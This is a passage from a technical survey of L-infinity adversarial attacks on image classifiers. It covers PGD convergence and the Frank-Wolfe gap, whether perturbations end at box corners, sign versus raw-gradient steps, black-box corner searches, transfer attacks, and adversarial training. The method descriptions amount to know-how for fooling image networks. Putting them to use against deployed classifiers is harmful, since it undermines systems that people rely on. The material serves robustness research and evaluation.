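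A local maximum is therefore a corner if no slope is zero there. At an untouched picture, a slope is exactly zero only for a special reason, such as an inactive ReLU or rounding. But a local maximum can have a zero slope without any such reason. If changing an entry helps only up to a point, the entry settles where its slope is zero, as the second entry in the example would with smaller steps.

ReLU networks need a different argument because their loss is not smooth. The cross-entropy is convex within each linear region, so at a local maximum, any entry of the perturbation strictly between its limits must lie either on a flat stretch of the loss or at a point where some unit switches on or off. At a switching point, the slope can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero, and PGD with a fixed step size will then keep stepping back and forth across that point.

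These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a maximum. A local minimum inside the box also has zero slopes, and so does an unperturbed image whose gradient rounds to zero.

### Measuring how much is left to gain

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned these conditions into a number:

gap = ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ

Here g is the gradient at the current point, not at the original picture. If the loss were linear with gradient g, moving from the centre of the box to the best corner would raise it by ε‖g‖₁, and moving to the current point would change it by g·δ. The gap is the difference, ε‖g‖₁ − g·δ, which is how much the linear approximation could still rise. Wang, Ma and colleagues call this gap the First-Order Stationary Condition, and adapted it from a measure that Frank and Wolfe introduced in 1956.

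The gap is the sum of ε|gᵢ| − gᵢδᵢ over all entries. No term can be negative, and a term is zero only if the slope is zero or the entry is at the limit its slope points to. In the two-entry example, the gap starts at 0.300, goes to 0.132, 0.148 and 0.012, then alternates between 0.108 and 0.012. It is zero at the true maximum, (0.1, 0.05). At the corner the fast gradient sign method chooses, it is 0.200, because the slope of the second entry has reversed there.

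Wang, Ma and colleagues list two cases where the gap is zero: the whole gradient vanishes, or δ equals ε·sign(g). The maximum in the example fits neither case if sign(0) is 0, because its first entry is at a limit and the slope in its second entry is zero. Whether attacks end at corners depends on such mixed cases.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a variant of adversarial training, repeats the two cases for an input with a single entry, where no mixed case can occur. If the attack has enough steps to reach the limit, a positive gap means that the slope changed sign along the attack's path. The paper uses this to argue that poor convergence is a sign that the loss is rugged around the picture.

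A small gap also shows that the entries with steep slopes are near their limits, though the others may not be. Each entry adds to the gap at least its absolute slope times its distance from the nearer limit, so dividing the gap by ‖g‖₁ gives an upper bound on the average distance to the nearer limit, weighted by absolute slope. At step 3 of the example, this bound is 0.012/2.2, or about 0.005, even though the second entry is 0.06 from its limit.

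The gap has three weaknesses as a test of whether an attack has finished:

- **Switching points.** The two-unit ReLU function described earlier peaks at δ = 0.5 when ε = 1. Just left of the peak its slope is 1 and the gap is 0.5, although the attack has almost nothing left to gain.
- **Small gradients.** The gap cannot exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, so it is close to zero wherever the gradient is, including at a picture the network classifies correctly with near certainty.
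- **Pixel limits.** A black pixel with a slope of −1 cannot get any darker, yet it adds a full ε to the printed formula. Replacing each ±ε with the entry's actual limit corrects this.

For a concave loss, which curves downwards everywhere, the gap is an upper bound on how far the current loss is below the maximum. The loss in the example is concave, and at step 3 it is 0.001 below the maximum, while the gap is 0.012. A network's loss is generally not concave, so the box may contain a better point even when the gap is zero.

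In practice, stronger attacks have smaller gaps. Wang, Ma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and sorted the results by gap into 20 groups, ranging from 0 to 0.1. As the gap shrank, average loss rose and accuracy fell, both roughly linearly. They also followed 20 randomly chosen pictures step by step. The gap fell consistently towards zero, while the loss levelled off at widely different values, so the gap is more useful than the loss for comparing progress across pictures. The near-zero gaps also mean that PGD came close to meeting the conditions for a local maximum, which pushes the entries with steep slopes towards their limits.

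### What happens as the steps shrink

If α is very small, PGD follows a nearly continuous path. To describe this path, Weigand and colleagues fix a total time T, divide it into n steps of size T/n, and let n grow.

They prove that the attack's positions approach a path along which no entry moves faster than one unit per unit of time, and the loss rises as fast as that speed limit and the box allow. Away from the boundary of the box, the fastest possible rate is the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the dual of the L-infinity norm. The theorem requires a loss whose gradient changes without jumps and at a bounded rate, so it doesn't directly cover ReLU networks.

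In the two-entry example, both entries first rise at full speed. The second reaches its peak and stops at time 0.05, while the first continues to its limit at time 0.1. The path ends exactly at the maximum, on an edge of the box. Shrinking the steps has removed the oscillation, but the second entry still stops short of its limit. Weigand and colleagues point out the same behaviour in their own example, where the path moves at constant speed and then stops abruptly at the optimum. Their theorem does not guarantee that the path ends at a corner, and if T is less than ε, a path that starts at the original picture cannot reach the limit in any entry.

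The convergence also holds only "up to subsequences," meaning that one sequence of ever smaller step sizes leads to such a path, but another may lead to a different one. Weigand and colleagues show why with a function that depends on only one of two entries. The path that moves only that entry and the path that moves both equally are both steepest, because the slope in the other entry is zero, just as a zero slope creates a tie between corners in a single step. If each path runs until it reaches the limit, the first ends in the middle of an edge and the second at a corner, with the same loss.

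### How much the extra steps gain

The extra steps made little difference on the adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier, but they matter much more on ordinary ImageNet networks. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the fast gradient sign method's error rate stayed below 70% even at a limit of 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. In tests by Moon and colleagues, at a limit of 0.01, or about 2.6 on that scale, 20 steps of PGD made the Inception v3 network misclassify 99.5% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. The two results come from separate experiments with slightly different measures, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points.

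Taking more steps also strengthens attacks on adversarially trained networks, up to a point. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 50% under seven steps of PGD to 46% under the strongest attacks they tested. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find much better points than PGD does. As evidence, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers. They acknowledged that a few isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, but these would be hard to find by following gradients.

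Results on newer networks are broadly consistent with the conjecture. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested three robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 4/255. It compared Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD succeeded on 16.0%, 13.1% and 20.7% of 1,000 pictures, and AutoAttack on 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8%, so adding the other attacks gained about one percentage point. The comparison shows that other known attacks add little to PGD-style attacks on these networks, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerable pictures all of them miss.

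### How many entries end at their limits

Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255 and plotted the distribution of the perturbation's entries. They found that most entries were at +ε or −ε, but did not give a percentage. They reported similar results on ImageNet.

Wang, Chang and colleagues took 1,000 adversarial examples that AutoAttack had produced at ε = 4/255 and grouped the entries of the perturbations by absolute size. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the entries were at ±ε, compared with 42.23% on ImageNet. The remaining entries fell into four groups of smaller changes, each holding between 6% and 9% of the entries on CIFAR-10 and between 12% and 19% on ImageNet. The paper's main text gives only the CIFAR-10 figure, to justify designing an attack that tries only ±ε at each pixel. The ImageNet figure supports that design much less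 well, since more than half of the entries there were smaller than ε in absolute size.

Both shares are higher than the 22% expected if every entry took one of the nine whole-number values from −4 to 4 with equal probability. But neither set of examples consists of corners, because many entries are strictly between −ε and ε. On average, this is true of about 900 of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 perturbation and about 87,000 of the 150,528 entries for an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

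Several things could explain why the ImageNet share is lower:

- **Pixel limits.** An entry that starts three steps from white can rise by only three steps. It would then be at its limit in the trimmed box, but a count of entries at ±ε would miss it. This probably accounts for only part of the difference of 28 percentage points. If the attack pushes half of such entries outwards, the share of entries within three steps of black or white would have to be 56 percentage points higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.
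- **Early stopping.** An attack that ends as soon as the label changes may leave entries partway to their limits. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many entries, so small changes add up to a larger effect and the label may change sooner. How much this matters depends on the step size, since an attack that begins with very long steps puts most entries at their limits immediately.
- **Reversals.** The two datasets also involve different networks. If the slopes change sign more often within the box around an ImageNet picture, more entries will oscillate or settle inside.

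Moon and colleagues' remark about ImageNet supports early stopping as the explanation, because they ran PGD to convergence and found most entries at ±ε, even though pixel limits and reversals would have affected their results too. This evidence is thin, since they attacked different networks and published no ImageNet figure. A better test would be to run one attack on the same pictures with and without early stopping, and count the entries at the limits of the trimmed box.

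An observation by Mądry and colleagues suggests that PGD does not end at corners. They ran it from different starting points and report that the distances between the local maxima it found were close to the expected distance between two random points in the box, and that the angles between the maxima were nearly 90°. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two random corners are about 2.46 apart, while two points drawn uniformly from the box are about 1.42 apart. If they meant uniformly drawn points, a typical entry of their perturbations was about 0.58ε in size rather than ε. A likely reason is that their runs began at random points and ended when the loss levelled off, after only a few steps, so many entries would not have had time to reach a limit. Their runs may therefore differ from those of Moon and colleagues mainly in how long the attack continued.

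Even a maximum at a corner can be at a different corner from the one the fast gradient sign method chooses. Mądry and colleagues found some successful perturbations δ for which g·δ is negative, where g is the gradient at the original picture. Under the linear approximation, these perturbations would lower the loss. Mądry and colleagues also found that perturbations agreed less with the original gradient as ε increased.

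### Searching the corners without gradients

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees the network's output scores or loss for each picture submitted, but not the gradient. Some of these attacks use only changes of +ε or −ε, so their success rates give a second test of how much an attacker loses by ignoring the interior of the box.

Moon and colleagues describe a corner by the set of entries that receive +ε; all other entries receive −ε. Their attack adds entries to the set as long as this raises the loss, then removes entries as long as that raises the loss. Finally, it compares the resulting corner with the opposite one and keeps the one with the higher loss.

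Trying entries one at a time would use too many queries, so the attack starts with square blocks of pixels that move together. The blocks are 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 32 by 32 on ImageNet, which gives 192 blocks across the three colours for each. If queries remain, the attack splits each block into four and searches again, down to single pixels. It also saves queries by storing each block's gain from its last test and retesting the block with the largest stored gain first.

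That shortcut would always find the best next block if adding an entry to a set never gained more after the set had grown, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues' logistic regression example, given earlier, shows that this property can fail, so they prove a weaker guarantee that subtracts a penalty for violations. The penalty is the worst violation multiplied by a factor that can grow with the square of the number of entries. For a whole picture, the penalty may be large enough to make the guarantee meaningless, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

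Two other attacks also search for signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's SignHunter flips all the signs at once, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, keeping a flip only if it raises the loss. If the loss were linear, one complete round down to single entries would find the best corner in about two queries per entry, or roughly 6,100 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Square Attack, the black-box member of AutoAttack, picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it helps.

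Wang, Chang and colleagues object that attacks that move whole blocks of pixels can reach only some of the corners, so they may never find the best one. This is true when the block size is fixed. An attack that splits its blocks down to single pixels can in principle reach any corner, though most runs of Moon and colleagues' attack end long before its blocks get that small.

GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time from the start. It ranks the pixels by the sum of their absolute gradient values on a substitute network that the attacker has full access to, then goes through them in that order. With three colours, each pixel has eight combinations of +ε and −ε, and the attack submits all eight to the target network. It keeps the best combination if that improves on the current picture and otherwise leaves the pixel unchanged. One pass over a CIFAR-10 picture takes 8,192 queries.

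The results below compare each attack with a gradient-based attack on the same network. Moon and colleagues used 20 steps of PGD, and Wang, Chang and colleagues used AutoAttack.

| Attack | Network | ε | Query limit | Average queries | Success | Success with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 20,000 | 1,261 | 48.0% | 47.2% |
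| Moon and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 722 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Moon and colleagues | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,141 | 81.3% | 99.5% |
| GreedyPixel | CIFAR-10, undefended | 4/255 | 20,000 | 1,997 | 100% | 100% |
| GreedyPixel | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 20,000 | 13,152 | 60.0% | 100% |
| GreedyPixel | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 400,000 | 23,003 | 99.9% | 100% |

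On the adversarially trained network, the corner search did about as well as PGD. They differed by 0.8 percentage points, or eight pictures out of 1,000, and a longer PGD run might have reversed the difference. Two black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from queries did worse on the same pictures, with success rates of 29.5% and 38.6%.

With 20,000 queries against ResNet-50, GreedyPixel can visit at most 2,500 of a picture's 50,176 pixels, and it fails on 40% of pictures. With 400,000 queries it fails on 0.1%, so the query limit caused nearly all the failures, rather than the restriction to ±ε. A shortage of queries could also explain Moon and colleagues' 81.3% at ε = 0.01, but they did not test a higher limit there.

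However, GreedyPixel's perturbations are usually not corners. The attack starts from the original picture and stops when the label changes, so the perturbation is zero at every pixel it has not reached. On CIFAR-10 it uses an average of 1,997 queries, which corresponds to about 250 pixels, or a quarter of the picture. The results in the table show that an attacker often needs to change only some of the pixels, each by the maximum allowed amount.

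The three robust CIFAR-10 networks provide a better test of corners. Wang, Chang and colleagues let each attack on them use all 20,000 queries without stopping early. This was enough to visit every pixel at least twice, so an entry stayed at zero only if moving its pixel to the limits never helped. GreedyPixel succeeded on 16.4%, 14.0% and 21.3% of pictures without access to the target's gradients. AutoAttack, which can use the whole box, succeeded on 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8%. The restriction to ±ε therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by at most half a percentage point, or five pictures in 1,000.

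The paper also claims, incorrectly, that after one full pass no change to a single pixel can improve the result. A later change can make an earlier choice wrong. Suppose ε = 1 and the attacker wants to raise 0.1δ₁ + 3δ₂ − δ₁δ₂. Starting from zero, the attack sets the first entry to 1 and then the second to 1, which gives 2.1. Changing the first entry to −1 would give 3.9. The claim does hold after a pass that changes nothing, but reaching a better corner may still require changing several pixels together.

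These success rates show that corners are nearly enough to change the label on the networks tested. The loss could still be highest somewhere other than a corner, because an attack only has to move the picture across the decision boundary, and many points in the box may lie beyond it.

The coin-toss argument from the linear case suggests why an attacker might lose so little by using only corners. Suppose we replace a successful perturbation inside the box with a random corner whose average position is the same. If the network's scores were linear in the picture, the average score would stay the same, and its standard deviation would be at most ε‖g‖₂, where g is now the gradient of the score. If the gradient's 3,072 entries were equal in size, that would be at most 1/55 of the largest score change an attacker could cause. Most of these corners would then score almost the same as the interior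 point, and some would score at least as high. For a real network the argument is only approximate, because the replacement can move an entry of the perturbation by nearly 2ε. It is weakest when a few pixels dominate the gradient, because the random changes then cancel over fewer entries.

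## Does taking the sign throw away useful information?

Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) moves an entry with a slope of 0.5 as far as an entry with a slope of 0.001. Several research groups consider this wasteful and have designed attacks that keep more information about the sizes of the slopes, under the same L-infinity limit. The corner proof refutes this objection for a single step that uses the whole limit, but it doesn't cover attacks with many steps or attacks on a network whose gradient the attacker can't compute.

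### The case against the sign

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that the loss rises fastest along the gradient when steps are measured by Euclidean distance. In the paper's example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and the sign step goes in the direction (1, 1), 33.7° away from the gradient.

Cheng and colleagues then approximate the total rise in loss as a sum with one term per step. Each term is the Euclidean length of the step, times the length of the gradient, times the cosine of the angle between them. Taking the sign usually makes the cosine smaller than 1, so they replace sign(g) with a multiple of g that has the same Euclidean length. Each step then points along the gradient, so its term can only grow, provided that no entry hits its limit.

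Han, Liu and colleagues (2022) make the same complaint in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, using the gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸) as an example. The sign step is (1, 1), although (1, 0) is much closer to the gradient's direction. But under the linear approximation, (1, 1) increases the loss very slightly more than (1, 0) does. Moving the second entry can hurt the attack only if the slope changes along the way or the attacker is targeting a different network from the one that supplied the gradient.

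### A single step with the whole limit

The table below tests the argument on Cheng and colleagues' gradient, (0.5, 0.1), with each entry limited to a change of 1.

| Step | Perturbation | Gain | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | (1, 1) | 0.60 | Yes |
| Gradient, scaled to fit the box | (1, 0.20) | 0.52 | Yes |
| Gradient, scaled to the sign step's Euclidean length | (1.39, 0.28) | 0.72 | No |
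| The same step after clipping | (1, 0.28) | 0.53 | Yes |

The cosine argument predicts the gain of 0.72, but achieving it requires moving the first entry 39% past its limit. Clipping that entry back to its limit makes the step worse than the sign step.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that clipping complicates the comparison, but they argue that the clipped step usually stays closer to the gradient than the sign step does, because clipping distorts only some entries. In the example, the clipped step is closer, at only about 4° from the gradient, but it gains less than the sign step. Closeness to the gradient is therefore the wrong measure for a single step under an L-infinity limit.

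### Why several smaller steps are a different problem

An attacker who takes ten steps usually sets the step size α to about a tenth of ε. The sign step is the best step inside a box of radius α around the current picture, but the attacker chose that box. The original problem only limits the total change to each entry to ε, so an entry with a steep slope could move by 3α in the first step and stay within the limit.

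The small box is the region in which the attacker trusts the current gradient. An attacker who trusts it within a small sphere instead should step along the gradient itself. The L-infinity limit on the whole perturbation doesn't determine which shape is better for each step.

If the gradient never changed, taking the sign would still give the largest gain. Ten of Cheng and colleagues' equal-length steps would move each entry by ε times its absolute slope divided by the root-mean-square slope, capped at ε. For slopes drawn from a Gaussian distribution, about 32% of the entries would reach their limits, and the total gain would be 86% of the best corner's. A larger multiple of the gradient would push more entries to their limits, and a very large one would end at the same corner as the sign step. Keeping the sizes of the slopes can therefore help only if the gradient changes during the attack.

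The two-entry example used earlier for PGD shows how the gradient's magnitudes can help. The loss rises by 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 10δ₂², and ε is 0.1. Sign steps of 0.04 make the second entry jump back and forth around its best value of 0.05, because the steps don't shrink as the slope does. If the attacker instead adds 0.05 times the gradient, the first step goes to (0.1, 0.05), the exact maximum, and the attack stays there because the second slope is now zero.

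The multiplier of 0.05 was a lucky choice, however. With a multiplier of 0.1, the second entry alternates between 0 and 0.1 forever, and with 0.001, the first entry needs 50 steps to reach its limit.

This sensitivity arises because the sign discards both the relative sizes of the slopes and the overall size of the gradient. Discarding the overall size is often convenient. A network that classifies a picture with near certainty can have a tiny gradient there, and the sign lets the attacker move that picture as far per step as any other. Cheng and colleagues keep this benefit by rescaling the gradient at every step, but an attacker who adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient loses it.

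The dispute remains even when the steps are small. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that read both pictures and text, notes that the effect of taking signs can shrink only in proportion to the step size α. The gain from each step also shrinks in proportion to α, so the relative effect can stay the same. In the limit of very small steps, a sign attack and a raw gradient attack follow different paths and may end at different local maxima.

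### An objection from optimization theory

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai et al., 2026) describes the sign step as an ordinary gradient step in which entry i has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|, which grows without limit as the slope gᵢ approaches zero. Standard convergence proofs require step sizes to shrink over time, so they don't apply to sign attacks. The paper proposes an attack whose step sizes can only fall. For a concave loss, it proves that the gap between the maximum loss and the loss at the attack's average position shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

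The result applies less to convex losses, which are highest at corners of the box. Tao and colleagues call concavity a mild assumption because the box is small and a successful attack raises the loss. But a convex loss can rise too, so a successful attack isn't evidence that the loss is concave.

Their printed algorithm also differs from its description. It keeps a running sum of gradients, m, with each gradient divided by its L1 norm. Each entry of m gets a multiplier that starts at 1 and changes to 1/|mᵢ| only if that is smaller. With thousands of pixels, the entries of m are normally far below 1, so the multipliers stay at 1. Taken literally, the algorithm adds m itself, with an overall step size that falls over time. It therefore keeps the relative sizes of the slopes, much as Cheng and colleagues do.

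### A seven-step test

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested the effect of taking the sign by comparing three seven-step attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. They used the CIFAR-10 test images and ε = 8/255.

The first attack is ordinary PGD, which adds α·sign(g) to the perturbation at each step and then clips the result to the box. The second, raw PGD, adds a multiple of g instead and clips in the same way. The third, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps a running total that it never clips. At each step, it computes g at the picture perturbed by a clipped copy of the total, then adds a multiple of g to the unclipped total. The final perturbation is also a clipped copy, so it obeys the limit.

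A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Accuracy after 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 7 | Entries at ±ε after 2 steps | After 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.51% | 52.80% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 52.5% | 86.9% |
| Raw PGD | 58.74% | 50.36% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 39.6% | 59.1% |
| RGD | 55.65% | 47.58% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 52.5% | 70.6% |

Raw PGD is ahead of PGD for the first three steps but falls behind by the end. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to clipping. When a steep slope pushes an entry far past ε, clipping brings it back to ε, which discards the size of the push.

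Suppose ε = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1, and one entry has a slope of 5 at the first step and −1 at the second. Raw PGD moves the entry to 0.5, clips it to 0.1, and then moves it back to 0. In RGD the running total rises to 0.5 and then falls only to 0.4, because the second slope is weaker than the first, so the clipped entry stays at 0.1.

If the attack starts at the original picture, the running total is the multiplier times the sum of all gradients so far. Optimization researchers call this dual averaging, or lazy projection. RGD therefore differs from PGD in two ways: it keeps the sizes of the slopes, and it retains earlier steps. Separating these effects would require a fourth attack that accumulates signs without clipping. Comparing PGD with raw PGD comes closer to isolating the effect of the sign, and after seven steps PGD, which uses the sign, is ahead by 1.35 percentage points.

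### Why more entries at the limit did not mean a stronger attack

PGD finished with 86.9% of its entries at ±ε, compared with 70.6% for RGD, yet RGD was slightly stronger. Moving an entry to its limit gains almost nothing when its slope is close to zero. If the slopes follow a Gaussian distribution, the 30% of entries with slopes closest to zero contribute about 7% of the largest possible gain. RGD tends to leave such entries inside the box because their slopes add up to little over the attack, whereas PGD moves them by the same step size as the rest. An entry whose slope reverses partway may even gain more inside the box than at its limit.

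After two steps, PGD and RGD had the same share of entries at ±ε, but accuracy was 5.2 percentage points lower under RGD. The attacks must have differed in which entries they had moved to the limits, or in which direction. Some of RGD's early lead may come from its starting point, since PGD began at a random point in the box and the other two attacks began at the original picture.

Yang and colleagues attribute PGD's advantage over raw PGD to larger changes in the perturbation at each step, which bring more entries to the boundary. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. The theorem gives an upper bound on the rise in loss in one step, and the bound grows with the size of the change and with the loss before and after the step. A large change therefore allows a large rise but does not guarantee one.

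The paper's measurements also fit the explanation poorly. From the fourth step on, raw PGD changed the perturbation more than PGD (an average of 0.0048 per entry against 0.0032 at the seventh step), but it lowered the model's accuracy less. RGD changed the perturbation less than PGD at every step, yet it was the strongest of the three attacks.

### How much the difference matters

RGD's final lead over PGD is 0.31 percentage points, or 31 pictures in 10,000. Yang and colleagues repeated the seven-step comparison in 19 other settings across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. RGD was stronger than PGD in 17 and tied in two. The median difference was 0.33 points and the largest was 1.15. Most of the differences are larger than the variation between the five runs, so they are probably real, though small.

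Raw PGD beat ordinary PGD in four of the 19 settings. Its worst result was on a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16/255, where it left accuracy at 19.11%, compared with 14.19% for PGD and 13.37% for RGD.

All these figures come after tuning. For PGD, Yang and colleagues searched seven step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε. For the two raw attacks, they searched a much wider range of multipliers, from 1 to at least 30,000, because input gradients can be very small. An attacker facing a new network would have to repeat that wider search. The starting point mattered less, changing the final accuracy for each attack on the ResNet-18 by no more than 0.16 points.

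RGD's advantage also shrinks as the attack gets longer. Yang and colleagues replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD attack with RGD steps. On one CIFAR-10 network at 16/255, this lowered accuracy after two steps from 24.75% to 21.72%, but after all 100 steps the two versions reached 9.63% and 9.58%. Across the 11 networks tested, the final difference ranged from zero to 0.33 points. The sizes of the slopes seem to help an attacker make fast early progress, but a long sign attack lowers accuracy by nearly as much.

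The largest differences appeared when Yang and colleagues used the attacks for adversarial training. Under ten-step PGD, a ResNet trained with five-step RGD had a robust accuracy of 44.67%, compared with 29.32% for one trained with five-step PGD. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was lower, at 76.35% compared with 84.41%. The 15-point gap in robust accuracy is surprising because the two attacks usually differ by less than one point, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs for this experiment. With ten training steps and a wider network, using RGD instead of PGD raised accuracy from 48.33% to 52.19% under attack and from 80.53% to 86.04% on unaltered pictures.

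Discarding the sizes of the gradient's entries can also help the attacker. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained in the ordinary way with ones trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its answers. A Euclidean PGD attack with a limit of 7.0 left the ordinary network with 5.00% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning network with 55.77%. Sign-based PGD with a limit of 8/255 left the ordinary network with 13.35% and the reinforcement-learning network with 15.76%.

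If both tests used pixel values between 0 and 1, the whole 8/255 box fits inside the Euclidean limit of 7.0, so the Euclidean attacker could have used every adversarial example that the sign attack found. For at least 40% of the pictures, it missed an adversarial example that was within its limit. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning disrupts the gradient in ways that matter less once the attacker keeps only the signs.

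### Attacks that have to work on another network

Most of the evidence against taking the sign comes from transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and uses it against a target network whose gradient is unknown. Cheng and colleagues' sign attacks already fooled the substitute on nearly 100% of pictures, which left almost no room for improvement on that network.

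A transfer attack aims to raise the target model's loss, so under the linear approximation the best perturbation is the corner given by the signs of the target's slopes. An attacker who can only guess those slopes maximizes the expected gain by taking the sign of each expected slope, which also gives a corner. Uncertainty about an entry's slope is therefore no reason to move that entry less, as long as the target's loss is close to linear. Any benefit from keeping the sizes of the slopes must come from curvature or from the path the attack takes.

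Agreement between the two networks' gradient signs does seem to matter. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies attacks that randomly resize the picture before computing each gradient, which helps some transfer attacks and hurts others. On all eight pairs of networks tested, the success rate rose when resizing increased the average sign agreement over the course of the attack, and fell when resizing reduced it.

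Cheng and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks in ten steps with a limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Replacing the sign with the gradient, rescaled to the same Euclidean length, raised the success rate on other ordinary networks by an average of 9.8 percentage points. A second version raised it by 18.7 points. It scaled the gradient so that the entry with the K-th smallest absolute slope moved by exactly α, with K set to 120,000 out of 268,203 entries.

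For Gaussian slopes, that choice makes each step before clipping about 1.7 times as long as the sign step, so the larger improvement may come partly from longer steps rather than a better direction. Cheng and colleagues also picked K by measuring success on the target networks, while the sign attack kept its standard step size.

Their improvement mostly vanished when the attack used momentum, which makes each step follow a running sum of past gradients. The equal-length version then brought no noticeable gain, and the second version gained 3.3 points. They suggest that the accumulated gradients are so large that clipping affects most pixels.

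Han and colleagues' method compresses the differences between slopes. The formula printed in 2022 leaves out the signs and moves the entry with the smallest slope farthest, when it should move that entry least. The code presumably used a different formula, since the attack fooled the substitute model on nearly every picture. In a longer paper with the same title, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a corrected formula. It takes the logarithm of each absolute slope, standardizes the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, squeezes them into the range from 0 to 2, and restores the signs.

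For the gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸), the new formula gives (1.46, 0.54), so an entry whose slope is 80 million times smaller still moves 37% as far. With only two entries, standardizing gives the same pair of values whenever the slopes differ in size. In a full image, an entry one standard deviation above the mean moves 2.7 times as far as one that is one standard deviation below it.

They tested the rescaling with and without a second technique, which averages the gradient over randomly shifted copies of the picture. These are the success rates when they computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tried them on Inception v4:

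| Gradient used at each step | With the sign | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| At the current picture only | 21.7% | 31.4% |
| Averaged over sampled pictures | 43.9% | 60.3% |

Averaging and rescaling both help, but averaging helps more. In a stronger attack that also used momentum and several transformations of the picture, averaging raised the success rate from 84.0% to 91.9%, while rescaling added only 1.4 points. Raising the top of the rescaling range from 2 to 5, which let entries with steep slopes move farther, lowered success on one adversarially trained target from 67.5% to 54.7%, compared with 64.7% for the sign attack.

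In Yang and colleagues' transfer tests, keeping the raw gradient sizes was not enough by itself to improve on PGD. On ImageNet at 8/255, with perturbations computed on a ResNet-50, PGD fooled a DenseNet-121 on 54.52% of pictures, raw PGD on 24.34% and RGD on 59.42%. PGD transferred less well than RGD even though it was slightly more successful on the ResNet-50 itself, at 99.97% against 99.30%.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) keeps a different kind of size information. Its attack divides each entry's slope by the root-mean-square of that entry's slopes so far. The first step is therefore the sign step, and later steps are shorter for entries whose slopes have shrunk. Against Inception v3 at 8/255, this raised the success rate from 20.6% to 21.4% without momentum. A similar change to the attack with momentum raised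 it from 36.8% to 38.4%. Both gains are much smaller than the 16 points gained by adding momentum while keeping the sign.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* reports a larger failure of the sign. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute and Inception v3 as the target, success fell from 37.1% after two iterations to 15.5% after 20. Tao and colleagues attribute the fall to step sizes that do not decay. But the extra iterations may also have fitted the perturbation more closely to the ResNet-50, which would raise the substitute's loss while helping less on the target. Cheng and colleagues say that repeated sign steps generally have this effect. The size of the perturbation could also matter. If the step size is ε divided by the number of iterations, every entry whose slope is nonzero at both steps ends at 0 or ±ε after two iterations, while 20 iterations with frequent sign reversals can leave many entries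 close to zero.

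## What happens when a network is trained on these corner perturbations?

Adversarial training needs a new perturbation for every picture at each weight update. One sign step adds a single forward and backward pass to an update, while seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) add seven. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020), training a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours without an attack, 2.9 hours with one attack step and 9.1 hours with seven. The attacks followed the gradient under a Euclidean limit, but sign steps take about as long.

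The cheaper method works only while sign(g) points to a damaging corner. Training changes the network, so it also changes where sign(g) points.

### Early failures on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on a mixture of unaltered pictures and single-step adversarial examples, each aimed at the label the network considered least likely. When each pixel value could change by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network classified 73.9% of pictures correctly after one such step, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Repeated small steps reduced its accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%.

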